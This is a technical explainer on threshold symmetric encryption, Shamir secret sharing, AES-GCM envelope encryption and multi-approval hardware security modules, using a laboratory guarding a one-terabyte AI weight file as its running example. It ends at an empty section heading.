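# Threshold symmetric encryption and distributed key wrapping for bulk data

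## How bulk data is encrypted and where shared control can enter

Threshold symmetric encryption and distributed key wrapping are methods for sharing control of a large encrypted file's key among several parties, so that none of them can open the file alone. They suit large files that must stay secret for years, such as a bank's backups or the weights of an AI model (the billions of numbers that training produces, and most of what a thief would need to run a copy). Organisations encrypt files of that size with symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, because they are fast. The key is usually 16 or 32 bytes long. According to Song, Li and colleagues, a central advantage of cryptosystems is that they reduce the security of a large, sensitive data set to the security of one very small key. This also makes the key a weak point, because anyone who copies it can read all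 the data, and the theft may go unnoticed since the original key stays in place.

The running example is a laboratory that stores a one-terabyte (10¹²-byte) weight file. Five custodians (people or servers, each holding one share of a secret key) control access to it. Three of the five must cooperate before a client (the machine that encrypts or decrypts) can read the file.

### AES and pseudorandom functions

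The cipher is nearly always AES, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose in 2000 after a public competition. AES is a block cipher, meaning that each key selects one permutation of the strings of a fixed length. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) sets that length at 16 bytes and allows keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. AES arranges the 16 bytes in a four-by-four grid, combines them with key material, and then runs 10, 12 or 14 rounds, with more rounds for longer keys. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed non-linear table, shifts the rows, mixes the columns (except in the last round) and XORs the result (adds it bit by bit, without carrying) with a round key computed from the main key. The non-linear table gives the cipher much of its strength, but it also makes AES awkward to compute when the key is split across five machines.

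AES output looks random to anyone without the key. Cryptographers model this behavior with a pseudorandom function (PRF). *Membrane* (2025), a design for access control in large shared data stores, defines a PRF in the standard way, as a deterministic function of a key k and a message x whose output, for each x, appears uniformly random to anyone who does not know k. Membrane builds its PRF from AES. Because a PRF is deterministic, the holder of k can regenerate a secret value from a public label instead of storing it.

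A permutation differs from a random function in that it never gives the same output for two different inputs. With 128-bit blocks, the difference becomes detectable at around 2⁶⁴ blocks, or about 295 million terabytes.

### From a block cipher to an encrypted file

One terabyte is 62.5 billion AES blocks. If the client simply encrypted each block under the same key, equal blocks of the file would give equal blocks of ciphertext, and patterns would show through. Counter mode avoids this by never feeding the file to the cipher at all. The client encrypts successive values of a counter and XORs the results with the file:

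Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES(K, counterᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the i-th block of the file and Cᵢ is the i-th block of ciphertext. Decryption applies the same operation to the ciphertext. The blocks do not depend on one another, so a client can process many in parallel or start in the middle.

Counter mode alone does not protect against tampering. If an attacker flips a bit of the ciphertext, the same bit of the plaintext flips on decryption, and an attacker who knows a stretch of the plaintext can change it to anything of the same length. Someone with write access to the storage but no key could therefore alter individual parameters in a weight file. Authenticated encryption makes such changes detectable by attaching a tag, a short checksum that only a holder of the key can compute.

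The most common way to get both from AES is Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which Dworkin (2007) specifies for NIST in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*. The client supplies the key, the plaintext, an initialization vector (IV) that it must never reuse with that key, and optionally associated data that the tag protects but that stays readable. With the recommended 96-bit IV, encryption works as follows.

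1. Encrypt a block of zeros to get a secret value H.
2. Append a 32-bit counter to the IV. Set aside the block with counter value 1, and encrypt the plaintext in counter mode from value 2 onwards.
3. Treat the associated data, the ciphertext and a final block holding their lengths as a sequence X₁, …, Xₘ, and compute X₁·Hᵐ ⊕ X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H, where the multiplication is that of a finite field with 2¹²⁸ elements.
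4. XOR the result with the encryption of the block set aside in step 2. This is the tag, normally 16 bytes.

To decrypt, the client recomputes the tag and compares. If the two differ it outputs an error and no plaintext.

Dworkin considers keeping the IV unique almost as important as keeping the key secret. Two messages encrypted under the same key and IV share a counter stream, so XORing the ciphertexts gives the XOR of the plaintexts. Worse, the repetition will probably let an attacker work out H, and with H the attacker can make valid tags for altered ciphertexts.

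### Why a large file goes in pieces

The 32-bit counter puts a ceiling on the length of one GCM message. The tag takes value 1, the plaintext gets values 2 to 2³² − 1, and that makes 2³² − 2 blocks, or 68,719,476,704 bytes: 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. Dworkin states the same limit as 2³⁹ − 256 bits. The laboratory's terabyte therefore needs at least 15 messages. (A binary terabyte, 2⁴⁰ bytes, needs 17, because sixteen full messages fall 512 bytes short.)

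In practice the pieces should be far smaller. The tag authenticates only the whole message, so a client that wants a few megabytes of a 64 GiB message has to process all of it before it can trust any byte. Longer messages also make forgery slightly more likely, and Ericsson's *Comments on NIST SP 800-38D* (2025) object that GCM tags therefore do not behave like ideal ones. Dworkin estimates that an attacker can forge a message of n blocks with probability of about n/2ᵗ for a tag of t bits. With a 128-bit tag, that is 2⁻⁹⁶ per attempt for a 64 GiB message and 2⁻¹¹² for a 1 MiB piece. Neither figure should worry the laboratory, so the better reason to use small pieces is that they are more convenient to check.

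Splitting the weight file into 1 MiB pieces produces 953,675 messages. Each carries a 12-byte IV and a 16-byte tag, which add about 27 megabytes in total. The client should include the piece's number and the total count in the associated data. Otherwise, an attacker could reorder the pieces or drop the last few, and every remaining tag would still be valid.

A second ceiling limits a client that draws its IVs at random to 2³² messages (about 4.3 billion) per key, because beyond that the risk of a repeated IV becomes too high. The ceiling does not apply to a client that builds 96-bit IVs from a device identifier and a running count. Split into 1 MiB pieces, the weight file uses about 0.02% of the 2³² messages.

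These limits date from 2007 and still stand, though NIST is revising them. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two workshops singled out the 2³² limit as a significant problem. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (June 2026) contains no draft text, but it announces that NIST will drop tags shorter than 96 bits, and it proposes a wider mode with 256-bit blocks and a 64-bit block counter. That counter would remove the reason for splitting data at 64 GiB.

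### Envelope encryption

The data key, which many products call a data-encryption key (DEK), encrypts the file itself. Storing it unencrypted beside the file would let anyone who can read both decrypt the file, and protecting a separate secret for each of thousands of files is a burden. The usual solution is envelope encryption, which adds a longer-lived key-encryption key (KEK) used only to encrypt data keys. Encrypting one key with another is called wrapping.

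1. The client generates a random 256-bit data key for this one file.
2. It encrypts the file, piece by piece, with AES-GCM under the data key.
3. It passes the data key to whoever holds the key-encryption key, who wraps it and returns the result.
4. It stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted file and erases the data key from memory.
5. To read the file later, a client sends the wrapped key to the holder of the key-encryption key, gets the data key back, and decrypts.

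A data key wrapped with AES-GCM takes 60 bytes: 32 for the key, 12 for the IV, and 16 for the tag. The holder of the key-encryption key handles only those 60 bytes, not the bulk data, so even slow or elaborate protection of the key-encryption key is practical. Large companies commonly entrust this key to a key management service, often backed by a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them.

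A data key is unlikely to approach the limit of 2³² messages, but a key-encryption key could, because a busy service may use one to wrap keys for many clients. AWS avoids this by deriving a fresh AES key for each request instead of encrypting directly under the long-lived key. Its key service generates a random 128-bit value, applies a PRF to it under the long-lived key, and uses the output as the AES key.

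*HiSE*, by Dey, Mukherjee and colleagues, describes a drawback of envelope encryption for databases. If one long-term key covers a large data set, an application that needs a single record must receive the key to all of them, and the key service can no longer limit what the application reads. An attacker who breaks into that application gets the whole data set. This matters less for a server that needs a model's entire weight file anyway than for an analyst looking up one payment among a billion.

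### What a threshold promises

In a t-of-n threshold scheme, any t of the n custodians can act together, while t − 1 of them can do nothing and learn nothing, even if they pool everything they have. With a three-of-five threshold, a thief must break into three custodians to open the weight file, and the laboratory can lose two and still read it. Raising the threshold to four means a thief must break into four, but losing two custodians then locks the file permanently.

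Here t always means the number of parties needed, but the literature does not use the letter consistently. *Thetacrypt* (2025), a service for running threshold schemes, uses t for the largest number of parties that together learn nothing, so the laboratory's arrangement would have t = 2 there.

*Adaptively secure Threshold Symmetric-key Encryption* (Mukherjee, 2020) states that security holds while the corrupt parties, who may collude, number fewer than the threshold. If they reach the threshold, security is lost. Secrecy also does not guarantee correct results, because a malicious custodian may send a wrong value, and a design needs extra machinery to detect it. The custodians can create the shares themselves through a joint protocol, or a dealer can create them. A dealer briefly knows the whole key and must be trusted to delete it. The threshold does not control what clients do with a data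 key after they obtain it with full approval, so a client can keep a copy.

### Why public-key schemes came first

Most research on threshold cryptography has dealt with public-key schemes, in which one key is public and its private counterpart signs or decrypts. Part of the reason is algebraic. In several classic schemes, the private key is an exponent x, and using it means computing y^x. If two parties hold x₁ and x₂ with x₁ + x₂ = x, each can raise y to its own share, and multiplying the results gives y^x without anyone assembling x. AES has no such structure, so XORing the encryptions of a block under two shares of a key gives nothing related to the block's encryption under the full key.

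There was also less demand for splitting symmetric keys, because many of them protect a single connection and are then discarded, while a private signing key may serve for years and is an obvious thing to spread over several machines. A key for stored data, however, has to last as long as the data does. *Trustless Distributed Symmetric-key Encryption* (Le Mouël, Godon and colleagues, 2024) names splitting as one of the main ways to protect such a long-term key, alongside encrypting it and putting it in secure hardware, but still describes the symmetric case as less examined than the public-key one. *DiSE* (Agrawal, Mohassel and colleagues, 2018) presents a scheme in which both encrypting and decrypting need the custodians, and describes itself as the first formal treatment of distributed symmetric-key encryption.

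A laboratory could instead encrypt the data keys under an ordinary threshold public-key scheme. Dey and colleagues object that anyone can then encrypt, which could let in corrupted or poisoned data; in the symmetric setting, a client must contact the key servers before writing as well as before reading. The objection carries less weight if the laboratory already controls who may write to its storage, or signs its files.

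*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) includes AES among the primitives for which NIST wants threshold versions. So far, NIST lists 60 preview submissions from three rounds in 2026. Only three fall in a symmetric category, and two of those cover AES.

### Where the threshold can sit

For the laboratory's file, the threshold can apply to the data key, the key-encryption key, the rule for approving that key's use, or the cipher computation.

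If the threshold applies to the data key, the laboratory can split the key into five shares by Shamir's secret sharing and let the client reassemble it from any three. Alternatively, the laboratory can avoid storing the data key, as in DiSE, where each custodian computes its part of a distributed PRF and the client combines three parts into a key for a single message. If the threshold applies to the key-encryption key, the custodians hold shares of that key and unwrap data keys together without assembling it. If it applies only to the approval rule, one hardware module holds the entire key-encryption key and uses it only after three of the five custodians approve. If it applies to the cipher computation, the custodians run AES jointly on a shared key by secure multi-party computation, which lets them compute on secret inputs without revealing those inputs to one another. Processing the whole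 weight file this way would take 62.5 billion joint evaluations.

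## Splitting the AES key and reassembling it when needed

The simplest design splits the data key itself. The laboratory encrypts its weight file as usual, gives each custodian one share of the key, and erases the original key. To read the file, three custodians bring their shares to one machine, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the file.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) proposed the splitting method for safeguarding encryption keys. A single copy of a key is easy to lose, and several copies give a thief more places to look. Enforcing a threshold with padlocks takes many locks and keys, whereas Shamir's scheme needs only one number per custodian. Shamir quotes a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present, which takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Even a three-of-five threshold would take 10 locks and 6 keys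 per custodian.

### Sharing a number with a polynomial

Two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine one polynomial of degree at most t − 1. For a threshold of t, the dealer therefore chooses a polynomial f whose constant term, f(0), is the secret and whose other t − 1 coefficients are random, and gives custodian i the value f(i). All arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than both the secret and the number of custodians.

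Take the prime 17, a threshold of three, the secret 11 and the random coefficients 3 and 5:

f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17)

| Custodian (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 + 3x + 5x² | 19 | 37 | 65 | 103 | 151 |
| Share (remainder mod 17) | 2 | 3 | 14 | 1 | 15 |

To recover the secret, the machine uses Lagrange interpolation, which writes f(0) as a weighted sum of the shares. The weight λᵢ for custodian i is the product of j/(j − i) over the other custodians j who are present. For custodians 1, 2 and 3:

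- λ₁ = (2·3) / ((2 − 1)(3 − 1)) = 3
- λ₂ = (1·3) / ((1 − 2)(3 − 2)) = −3
- λ₃ = (1·2) / ((1 − 3)(2 − 3)) = 1

The sum is 3·2 − 3·3 + 1·14 = 11.

The weights depend on which custodians take part but not on the secret, so anyone can compute them. For custodians 1, 4 and 5 they are 13, 4 and 1. (Dividing by 3 modulo 17 means multiplying by 6, because 3·6 = 18 leaves remainder 1.) The sum is 13·2 + 4·1 + 1·15 = 45, which again leaves remainder 11 modulo 17.

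### Why two shares reveal nothing

A thief who steals shares 1 and 2, whose values are 2 and 3, can use the recovery formula to work out that the secret is 3·2 − 3·3 + f(3), or f(3) − 3. But f(3) could be any of 17 values, and each gives a different secret. For example, the polynomials 11x + 8x², with secret 0, and 12 + 10x + 14x², with secret 12, both pass through the two stolen points.

The candidates are also equally likely. The dealer drew the two coefficients from 17² = 289 equally likely pairs, and for each possible secret exactly one pair produces the stolen shares. These shares therefore had probability 1/289 whatever the secret was, so they give no reason to prefer one secret to another. TU Berlin's *Shamir's Secret Sharing* states that, in general, any t − 1 shares have the same uniform distribution for every secret.

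The proof works only if the coefficients are uniform, with zero allowed. If a programmer required a non-zero x² coefficient to guarantee a parabola, the thief could rule out 1 as the secret, because the stolen shares lie on the straight line 1 + x.

### From the toy to a 256-bit key

The direct way to split an AES-256 key is to treat it as one large number and work modulo a prime slightly above 2²⁵⁶. This requires special code for long integers, and Shamir advised cutting long secrets into blocks and sharing each block separately.

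McGrew, Patnala and Hoenes (2010), in *Threshold Secret Sharing*, split the key into single bytes and compute in GF(2⁸), a 256-element field that AES also uses. Addition in this field is XOR, and multiplication takes a few lookups in small tables. For a three-of-five split, the dealer makes 32 polynomials, one for each byte of the key, and draws 64 random bytes for their coefficients. Each share is 33 bytes, with one byte for x and 32 for the polynomials' values at x. The field allows at most 255 shares because the values at x = 0 are the secret, but McGrew and colleagues note that people typically use fewer than ten.

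OASIS's *SAM Threshold Sharing Schemes Version 1.0* (2022), an industry standard for the same method, includes test cases. In one, the threshold is two, the first secret byte is 74 (in hexadecimal) and the random coefficient is A8. Custodian 1's share is 74 ⊕ A8 = DC. For custodian 2, the program doubles the coefficient to 150, which is too long for a byte, so it XORs the result with 11B, the constant that defines multiplication in AES, to get 4B. Custodian 2's share is then 74 ⊕ 4B = 3F. The standard also permits a second constant, 11D, for compatibility with some RSA software. The laboratory should record the constant with the shares, because recombining them under the wrong one generally gives a wrong key and no error message.

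Recovering a key years later also requires software that can still read the shares. The 2010 draft expired without becoming an internet standard, but *Threshold Secret Sharing*, from the documentation of the Botan cryptographic library, lists it as the format Botan follows and mentions several other implementations. If none of them still worked, a programmer could rewrite the recovery step from the formula in an afternoon.

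### The case for reassembly

Two stolen shares give nothing away even to a thief with unlimited computing power. The file still depends on AES, of course, so the arrangement as a whole is not unconditionally secure, but splitting the key adds no second assumption that might fail. (The laboratory could share the weights themselves and drop AES, but each of the five shares would then be a terabyte long.)

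This guarantee covers only the mathematics, not the people and machines that carry it out. The random coefficients must be unpredictable. A thief who knew they were 3 and 5 would need only share 1, since 2 − 3 − 5 leaves 11 modulo 17. The shares must also reach the custodians without being intercepted. *Mind the Gap* (Kacsmar, Komlo and colleagues, 2020) describes two groups of journalists who use the same two-of-three scheme. In one group, Alice sends Bob and Carol their shares over a messaging channel, so anyone who can read both messages can reconstruct the key. In the other, the three meet around a laptop with no network connection, each save one share to a USB stick, and wipe the laptop. The laboratory should follow the second group's procedure.

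Splitting the key has large practical advantages. The ciphertext is ordinary AES-GCM, so any standard software can decrypt it once the key is reassembled. The laboratory can share control of a file it encrypted years ago by splitting the existing key and deleting every intact copy of it. Encryption runs at full speed because only the 32-byte key is split.

The scheme does not need servers. The shares can be kept on paper in five safes, where no network attacker can reach them. Shamir favors setting n = 2t − 1, as in three of five. Then, even if a fire destroys two shares and thieves copy two of the other three, the three surviving shares can still recover the key, and the thieves have too few to learn it.

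Auditing is easy too. The code is short, and because the OASIS test cases list the random bytes, a tester can check how a program creates shares as well as how it recombines them. McGrew and colleagues define an audit operation that takes a set of shares and reports only whether they would rebuild the secret. The custodians could run it once a year on an offline machine. That machine briefly computes the key, so it needs the same care as one used for a real recovery.

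Splitting suits keys that people rarely need. McGrew and colleagues distinguish two uses. An organisation can split a backup copy of a key and keep the original in service, which protects against loss but leaves the original as exposed as before. It can also split the key and delete the original, so that nobody can read the data without the custodians. The second use suits an archived weight file that the laboratory expects to open every few years. It is a poor fit for weights that servers load several times a day, because the custodians would have to gather each time or leave the key on the servers, which would defeat the purpose of splitting it.

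In *I Need this Back, Later!*, Wiese, Weinhold and colleagues (2018) field-tested a three-of-five split (N = 108) with shares stored offline on paper printouts and key tags. The method was practical but slow, and paper and tags did not differ significantly in whether people recovered their secrets. Three of five seemed enough in many cases, but with little margin, and they recommend raising both the threshold and the number of shares. For a key that has to last a decade, four of seven looks like a better choice.

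### The key has to exist whole on one machine

The key is a weighted sum of the custodians' shares, K = λ₁K₁ + λ₂K₂ + λ₃K₃. AES is not linear in its key, so the same weights cannot be used to combine its outputs. If it were linear, each custodian could encrypt a counter value under their own share, and the client could combine the three results without anyone seeing K.

The weights that recover K do not work on AES outputs, because the AES substitution table does not preserve XOR. The table replaces the byte 01 with 7C, 02 with 77, and 03 with 7B. The inputs satisfy 01 ⊕ 02 = 03, but the outputs give 7C ⊕ 77 = 0B, not 7B. Correcting for the constant that the table adds to every output (63) gives 68, which is also wrong. AES applies the table in every round and again when it computes the round keys.

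Making AES linear in its key would let custodians use their shares separately, but it would also expose the key. An attacker who knew the plaintext of two blocks could write down 256 linear equations in the 256 bits of the key and, in general, solve them.

Reassembling a split AES key requires one machine to hold the whole key. In *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019) present secret sharing as a way to protect secrets at rest, while nobody needs to use them. Using a key without recombining it requires either a function with suitable algebra or secure multi-party computation. Dey and colleagues prefer schemes that keep the key distributed at all times, because these avoid a single point of attack. Reassembly creates such a point each time someone opens the encrypted file.

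The best defense of reassembling the key is that the machine that decrypts the weight file will hold the weights anyway, so a thief who controls it can take them whether or not the key passes through its memory. This is mostly right when the key covers one file, but a key is much easier to steal unnoticed. A terabyte takes more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit link, and someone may notice. A thief who has already copied the encrypted file needs only the 32-byte key, which fits in a single network packet. Every design that gives the client a whole data key has this weakness, whether or not it uses reassembly.

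### One approval lasts forever

A machine that keeps the rebuilt key can decrypt the file again without the custodians' approval, so they depend on it to delete the key. In Shamir's example, a company's check-signing device reads the cards of any three executives, rebuilds the signing key, signs, and destroys the key. Shamir argues that the device needs no protection against inspection, since it stores no secret between uses. It does need protection against modification, because an altered device could keep the key. Kacsmar and colleagues list the deletion of sensitive material among the steps that depend on people and not on the protocol, and the custodians have no cryptographic way to check that the key was deleted.

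If recoveries are rare, the laboratory can rebuild the key on an offline machine while the custodians watch, then destroy the machine's storage. It can also re-encrypt the file under a new key after every recovery and split the new key. Re-encrypting takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, a small burden compared with gathering three people. It does not protect against someone who kept both the old key and a copy of the old ciphertext. Issuing new shares of the same key would not help either, because the machine held the whole key.

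The key also exists whole at the start, when the dealer splits it. Le Mouël and colleagues point out that organisations that do not trust one another may struggle to agree on a dealer. This matters less inside one laboratory, because the machine that first encrypts the file has to hold the AES key anyway. That machine can also split the key, so nobody has to trust an additional party.

### Wrong shares

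If custodian 3 misreads 14 as 15, the machine computes 12 instead of 11 and reports no error. The recombination procedure in the OASIS standard checks only that the shares have equal length.

A dishonest custodian who sees the other shares before submitting one can choose the reconstructed secret. Suppose custodian 3 sees the other two shares and wants the result to be 5. Custodian 3 can submit 8, since 3·2 − 3·3 + 8 = 5. Custodian 3 can also compute the true secret, while the others leave with a false one. Bellare, Dai and Rogaway (2020), in *Reimagining Secret Sharing*, warn that in Shamir's scheme a strong attacker could force the recovery of any secret by changing one share. At a minimum, custodians should enter their shares into the machine without showing them to one another.

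Decrypting the first 1 MiB piece of the weight file provides a first check on the key. If the key is wrong, the GCM tag check fails, which reveals an accidental error but does not identify the bad share. If all five custodians are present, the machine can try all ten groups of three. With one bad share, four of the groups give the right key; with two bad shares, one group does. If only three custodians are present and one share is bad, they cannot recover the key until another custodian arrives.

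McGrew and colleagues make the check independent of the file. Before splitting the key, the dealer appends its 32-byte SHA-256 hash, and after recombining the shares, the machine checks that the key and hash still match. With a 20-byte header, each share grows to 85 bytes. The check catches accidents and tampering by someone who doesn't know the key. It does not stop an attacker who knows the key and takes part in the recombination, because that attacker can adjust the key and hash parts of a single share so that they match again. Such an attacker has no need to steal the weights, but with write access to the storage could replace them with an altered file encrypted under the substituted key, and the custodians would open it without suspicion.

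Bellare and colleagues close this gap with a scheme that hashes the secret together with the dealer's random input and the rule for who may recover it, then encrypts the secret using the hash as the key. The scheme puts the ciphertext in a public part of every share and splits the key with Shamir's method. On recovery, the machine repeats the splitting and accepts the secret only if it gets the same shares. Each share therefore fits at most one secret, and a further layer identifies the bad shares whenever only one explanation is possible. Because the scheme relies on a hash function and a cipher, the shares no longer hide the secret from an attacker with unlimited computing power. The laboratory gives up little, since the secrecy of the weight file already depends on a cipher.

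## Keeping the key-encryption key in one hardware module that needs several approvals

Reassembling a split key puts it on an ordinary computer every time someone opens the file. A hardware security module (HSM) avoids this for the key-encryption key by keeping it whole inside one tamper-resistant device. The laboratory sets the device to unwrap data keys only after three of the five custodians approve. Custodians use signing keys or smart cards to prove their approval to the device, and they hold no part of the key-encryption key.

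A hardware module that requires several approvals is the main practical alternative to sharing a key, since many companies already own or rent such devices. Aumasson, in *Hardening HSMs for Banking-Grade Crypto Wallets*, draws on seven years' experience with three models. The module itself is a component inside a rack-mounted appliance or on an expansion card. It typically contains a processor with cryptographic accelerators, a minimal version of Linux, and firmware that the maker updates with signed packages, so the approval rule is implemented in software.

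### How the module checks approvals

The plainest method uses digital signatures. During setup, the laboratory loads the five custodians' public keys into the module, along with a rule that unwrapping needs three of them. To open the weight file:

1. The client writes a request that identifies the wrapped data key.
2. Three custodians each sign the request with their private keys.
3. The client sends the request and the signatures to the module.
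4. The module verifies each signature against the stored public keys, then checks that the signers satisfy the rule.
5. The module unwraps the data key and returns it over an encrypted connection.

Step 4 follows the procedure in AWS's *Internal communication security* for the modules behind its key service. The data key leaves the module in step 5, but the key-encryption key does not. Microsoft likewise states that keys generated in its Managed HSM service never leave the hardware in plaintext. A thief who controls the client can keep this file's data key but gets nothing that decrypts the laboratory's other files.

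The signatures must also cover a value that is new for each request, or the client could reuse the same three later. In AWS's CloudHSM, a service that rents out clusters of modules, the module issues a token for the other officers to sign. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes a similar process in which one administrator proposes an operation, the others sign challenges, and the proposal expires after 24 hours. Aumasson points out that blocking replays often requires the module to store state, such as a counter that only goes up. That complicates running two modules side by side, because signatures already used on one must not work on the other.

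Some makers use physical tokens instead of signatures. Thales' Luna modules split the login secret for a role among up to 16 physical keys, according to *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*. When enough holders present their keys, the module recombines the secret and logs that role in. Entrust's *nShield Security World v13.9.6 Management Guide* describes operator smart cards that each store a fragment of the keys protecting an application's keys. A quorum of these cards is needed to load an application key into the module.

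With Entrust's cards, the custodians approve a whole session. The key normally stays loaded while the last card remains in the reader. With "persistent" cards, it stays loaded after the card is removed, until the application disconnects, a time limit passes or the module loses power. While the key is loaded, the application can unwrap any number of data keys without further approval from the custodians.

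### Which actions need a quorum

The approval rule protects the weight file only if it covers unwrapping, and in many products it covers only administration. In Google Cloud's single-tenant service, a quorum must approve disabling, enabling, refreshing or deleting the customer's set of modules, and replacing an administrator's control key. Developers can create keys without a quorum and then use them like any other key in Google's key service. A three-of-five rule would therefore stop one administrator from destroying the laboratory's keys, but it would not stop one authorised developer from unwrapping the data key.

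Microsoft similarly requires a quorum to recover the whole module from backup, but controls the use of keys through roles assigned to individual users. In AWS's key service, the quorum restricts AWS's own operators, while customers' requests, including those that return unencrypted data keys, run over ordinary authenticated sessions. If each use doesn't require a quorum, a thief needs only one caller's credentials. Aumasson warns that anyone who has them can send the module requests freely.

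CloudHSM lets customers require a quorum for operations on an individual key as well as for administration. The key's quorum covers wrapping, unwrapping, sharing, signing and changes to its attributes, but not decryption. A wrapped data key is only 32 encrypted bytes, so if the key-encryption key may decrypt as well as unwrap, one user might submit the wrapped key as ordinary ciphertext and get the data key back. The laboratory should therefore create a key that can unwrap but not decrypt, and set its quorum at the same time, since AWS fixes the quorum value when the key is generated, imported or unwrapped. Unwrapping creates the data key as a new key inside the cluster, so getting it to the client takes a further step.

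Securosys' *Authorization Policy* comes closest to the design the laboratory wants. Each key can have a policy with separate rules for using the key, blocking it, unblocking it and changing the policy. The rule for use applies to every request to sign, decrypt or unwrap, and can require approvals from several groups, a waiting period and a deadline. The laboratory could require approval from three of five custodians and a 24-hour delay, and let any one security officer block the key during that delay.

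The laboratory has to set the policy when it creates the key, because it cannot add one later. An empty rule imposes no conditions, so if the laboratory filled in the rule for using the key but left the rule for changing the policy empty, one user could remove the quorum without anyone else's approval.

It is sensible for module makers to require several approvals only for administration, because people approve slowly. A payment company's servers may call a module thousands of times a second, which is too often for people to approve each request. Approval at every use suits an archived weight file that the laboratory opens twice a year much better. For weights that servers load all day, some of the approvers would have to be programs. This is possible with Securosys, which identifies approvers by public key, but the laboratory would then have to protect the programs' signing keys as well.

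### How the master key survives a broken module

If the only module holding the key-encryption key failed, the laboratory would lose every file wrapped under that key. Module makers therefore provide a backup that uses secret sharing.

In an nShield system, a master key encrypts the other keys so they can be stored on ordinary disks. When the laboratory sets up the system, the module makes an encrypted copy of the master key and splits the keys that protect this copy among a set of administrator smart cards. A quorum of these cards can load the master key onto a replacement module. At other times the cards belong in a safe, away from the modules. Entrust advises against requiring every card, because one faulty card would then make the set unusable. For operator cards it recommends a quorum of more than half, such as three of five, so that whoever holds a quorum knows that the remaining cards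 cannot form another.

Microsoft asks the customer to create at least three RSA key pairs and to send it only the public keys, which encrypt data that the matching private keys decrypt. The service uses Shamir's scheme to encrypt a backup file, which Microsoft calls the security domain, so that a chosen number of the private keys can open it. Microsoft recommends keeping the private keys offline, on separate devices in separate places.

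A backup also gives attackers another way to get the master key. Entrust and Microsoft both warn that an attacker with the recovery material could rebuild the system elsewhere, where the original module would not log or refuse any requests. Requiring three approvals for unwrapping achieves little if two cards are enough to restore the master key.

Losing too many custodians is also dangerous. Google Cloud requires a quorum to refresh its single-tenant service at least every 730 days. If the laboratory lost three of its five control keys, the remaining two would not be enough to approve the refresh. The service would eventually shut down, and Google could not restore access.

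### A rule and a lack of information

Microsoft's backup shows how this design differs from a threshold scheme. If opening the backup takes three of five private keys, a thief with the file and two of the keys cannot open it, because two shares do not contain the secret. The running module, however, still holds everything that went into the backup. According to Microsoft, one user with the administrator role can download the security domain again under a new set of keys, and the cryptography does not prevent that user from creating and keeping all of them. Microsoft offers the repeat download as a remedy for lost keys, and recommends alerts on such downloads and tight control of the role.

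In a threshold scheme, the computation requires the custodians' shares, so two of the laboratory's custodians cannot produce the result, whatever software they run. An HSM holds the whole key and can produce the result without any custodians, whose approvals only determine whether it does. A firmware bug, a dishonest manufacturer or a badly written policy can therefore reduce the number of custodians a thief needs from three to zero.

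Spare modules increase the risk of key theft. A laboratory needs at least two modules to withstand a hardware failure, and each holds the whole key, so a thief can attack whichever is weakest. In a threshold scheme, the custodians can stand in for one another without any of them holding the whole key.

Entrust's operator cards rely partly on splitting keys and partly on firmware. The keys that protect the application key exist only as fragments until enough cards are presented. Once a quorum has loaded the application key, the module holds the whole key, and only the firmware controls its use. By default, Entrust also stores a second copy that the administrator cards can recover.

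Rules can enforce conditions that shares cannot, such as making a custodian wait 24 hours or blocking a key during a break-in. Replacing a custodian requires changing only one public key in the policy, without issuing new shares. Custodian servers in a threshold scheme could also enforce delays. Those delays would again be rules in software, but a thief would have to defeat them on three machines.

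### The case for a single module

The module's clearest advantage is independent testing. FIPS 140 is the US standard for cryptographic hardware and software, and Microsoft's modules are validated at Level 3 of the current version, FIPS 140-3. Under NIST's timetable, federal agencies can use modules validated to FIPS 140-2 only in existing systems after September 21, 2026, so a new buyer should ask for FIPS 140-3. A laboratory whose customers demand validated hardware can order it today, while NIST is still collecting proposals for threshold AES.

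The module wraps keys with ordinary AES, so it needs no new mathematical assumptions. A company that already uses Google's shared modules can switch to keys in a single-tenant module without changing its code.

Speed matters more to a bank than to the laboratory, which needs only one unwrapping per file. Dey and colleagues say payment processing involves more than 50,000 events a second. They estimate that the version of DiSE that withstands malicious custodians handles at most a few hundred operations a second, even on a local network. An HSM does not need several machines to cooperate on each request, and Entrust's software can spread requests across a pool of modules.

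One module also gives the laboratory one policy to review and one log to read. Entrust's optional audit log records when custodians authorise a key, when the module loads or destroys it and, if the customer wishes, each use. The log is tamper-evident, and anyone with the public key can verify it. In a three-of-five scheme, each custodian's log may miss requests that the others served, so an auditor would need the logs of three custodians to be sure of a complete record.

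### Costs, updates and side channels

Dey and colleagues object that hardware security modules (HSMs) need dedicated facilities, have complex update procedures that may require designated staff, and leak information through side channels, which are by-products of a computation such as its timing. Their own scheme uses ordinary machines as key servers.

Renting a module addresses much of the first complaint. Google Cloud provisions, configures and monitors its single-tenant modules, but the customer gives up some control. Aumasson notes that customers cannot run their own code on cloud HSMs, and asks how they can be sure that the service is not an emulator. The restriction on code matters because a customer who owns a module can sometimes write an extension that adds a quorum the product lacks.

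Firmware updates are awkward partly by design. After an upgrade, an nShield module needs the administrator cards before it can load the master key again, so one technician alone cannot install new firmware and use it with the laboratory's keys. The custodians still have to trust the firmware, because manufacturers seldom publish the code.

The side-channel objection rests on weak evidence. Dey and colleagues cite the papers on Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on general-purpose processors that require the attacker's code to run on the same machine as the secret. An attacker can't run code that way on a module that runs only its maker's firmware, whereas the ordinary servers of a threshold scheme are typical targets. The concern still has some basis, because some modules accept extensions written by customers, some cloud providers let several customers share hardware, and Aumasson mentions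 side channels in YubiKeys, small USB security tokens. A leak from an HSM could expose the entire key, while a leak from a custodian's server would expose one share.

### When the firmware fails

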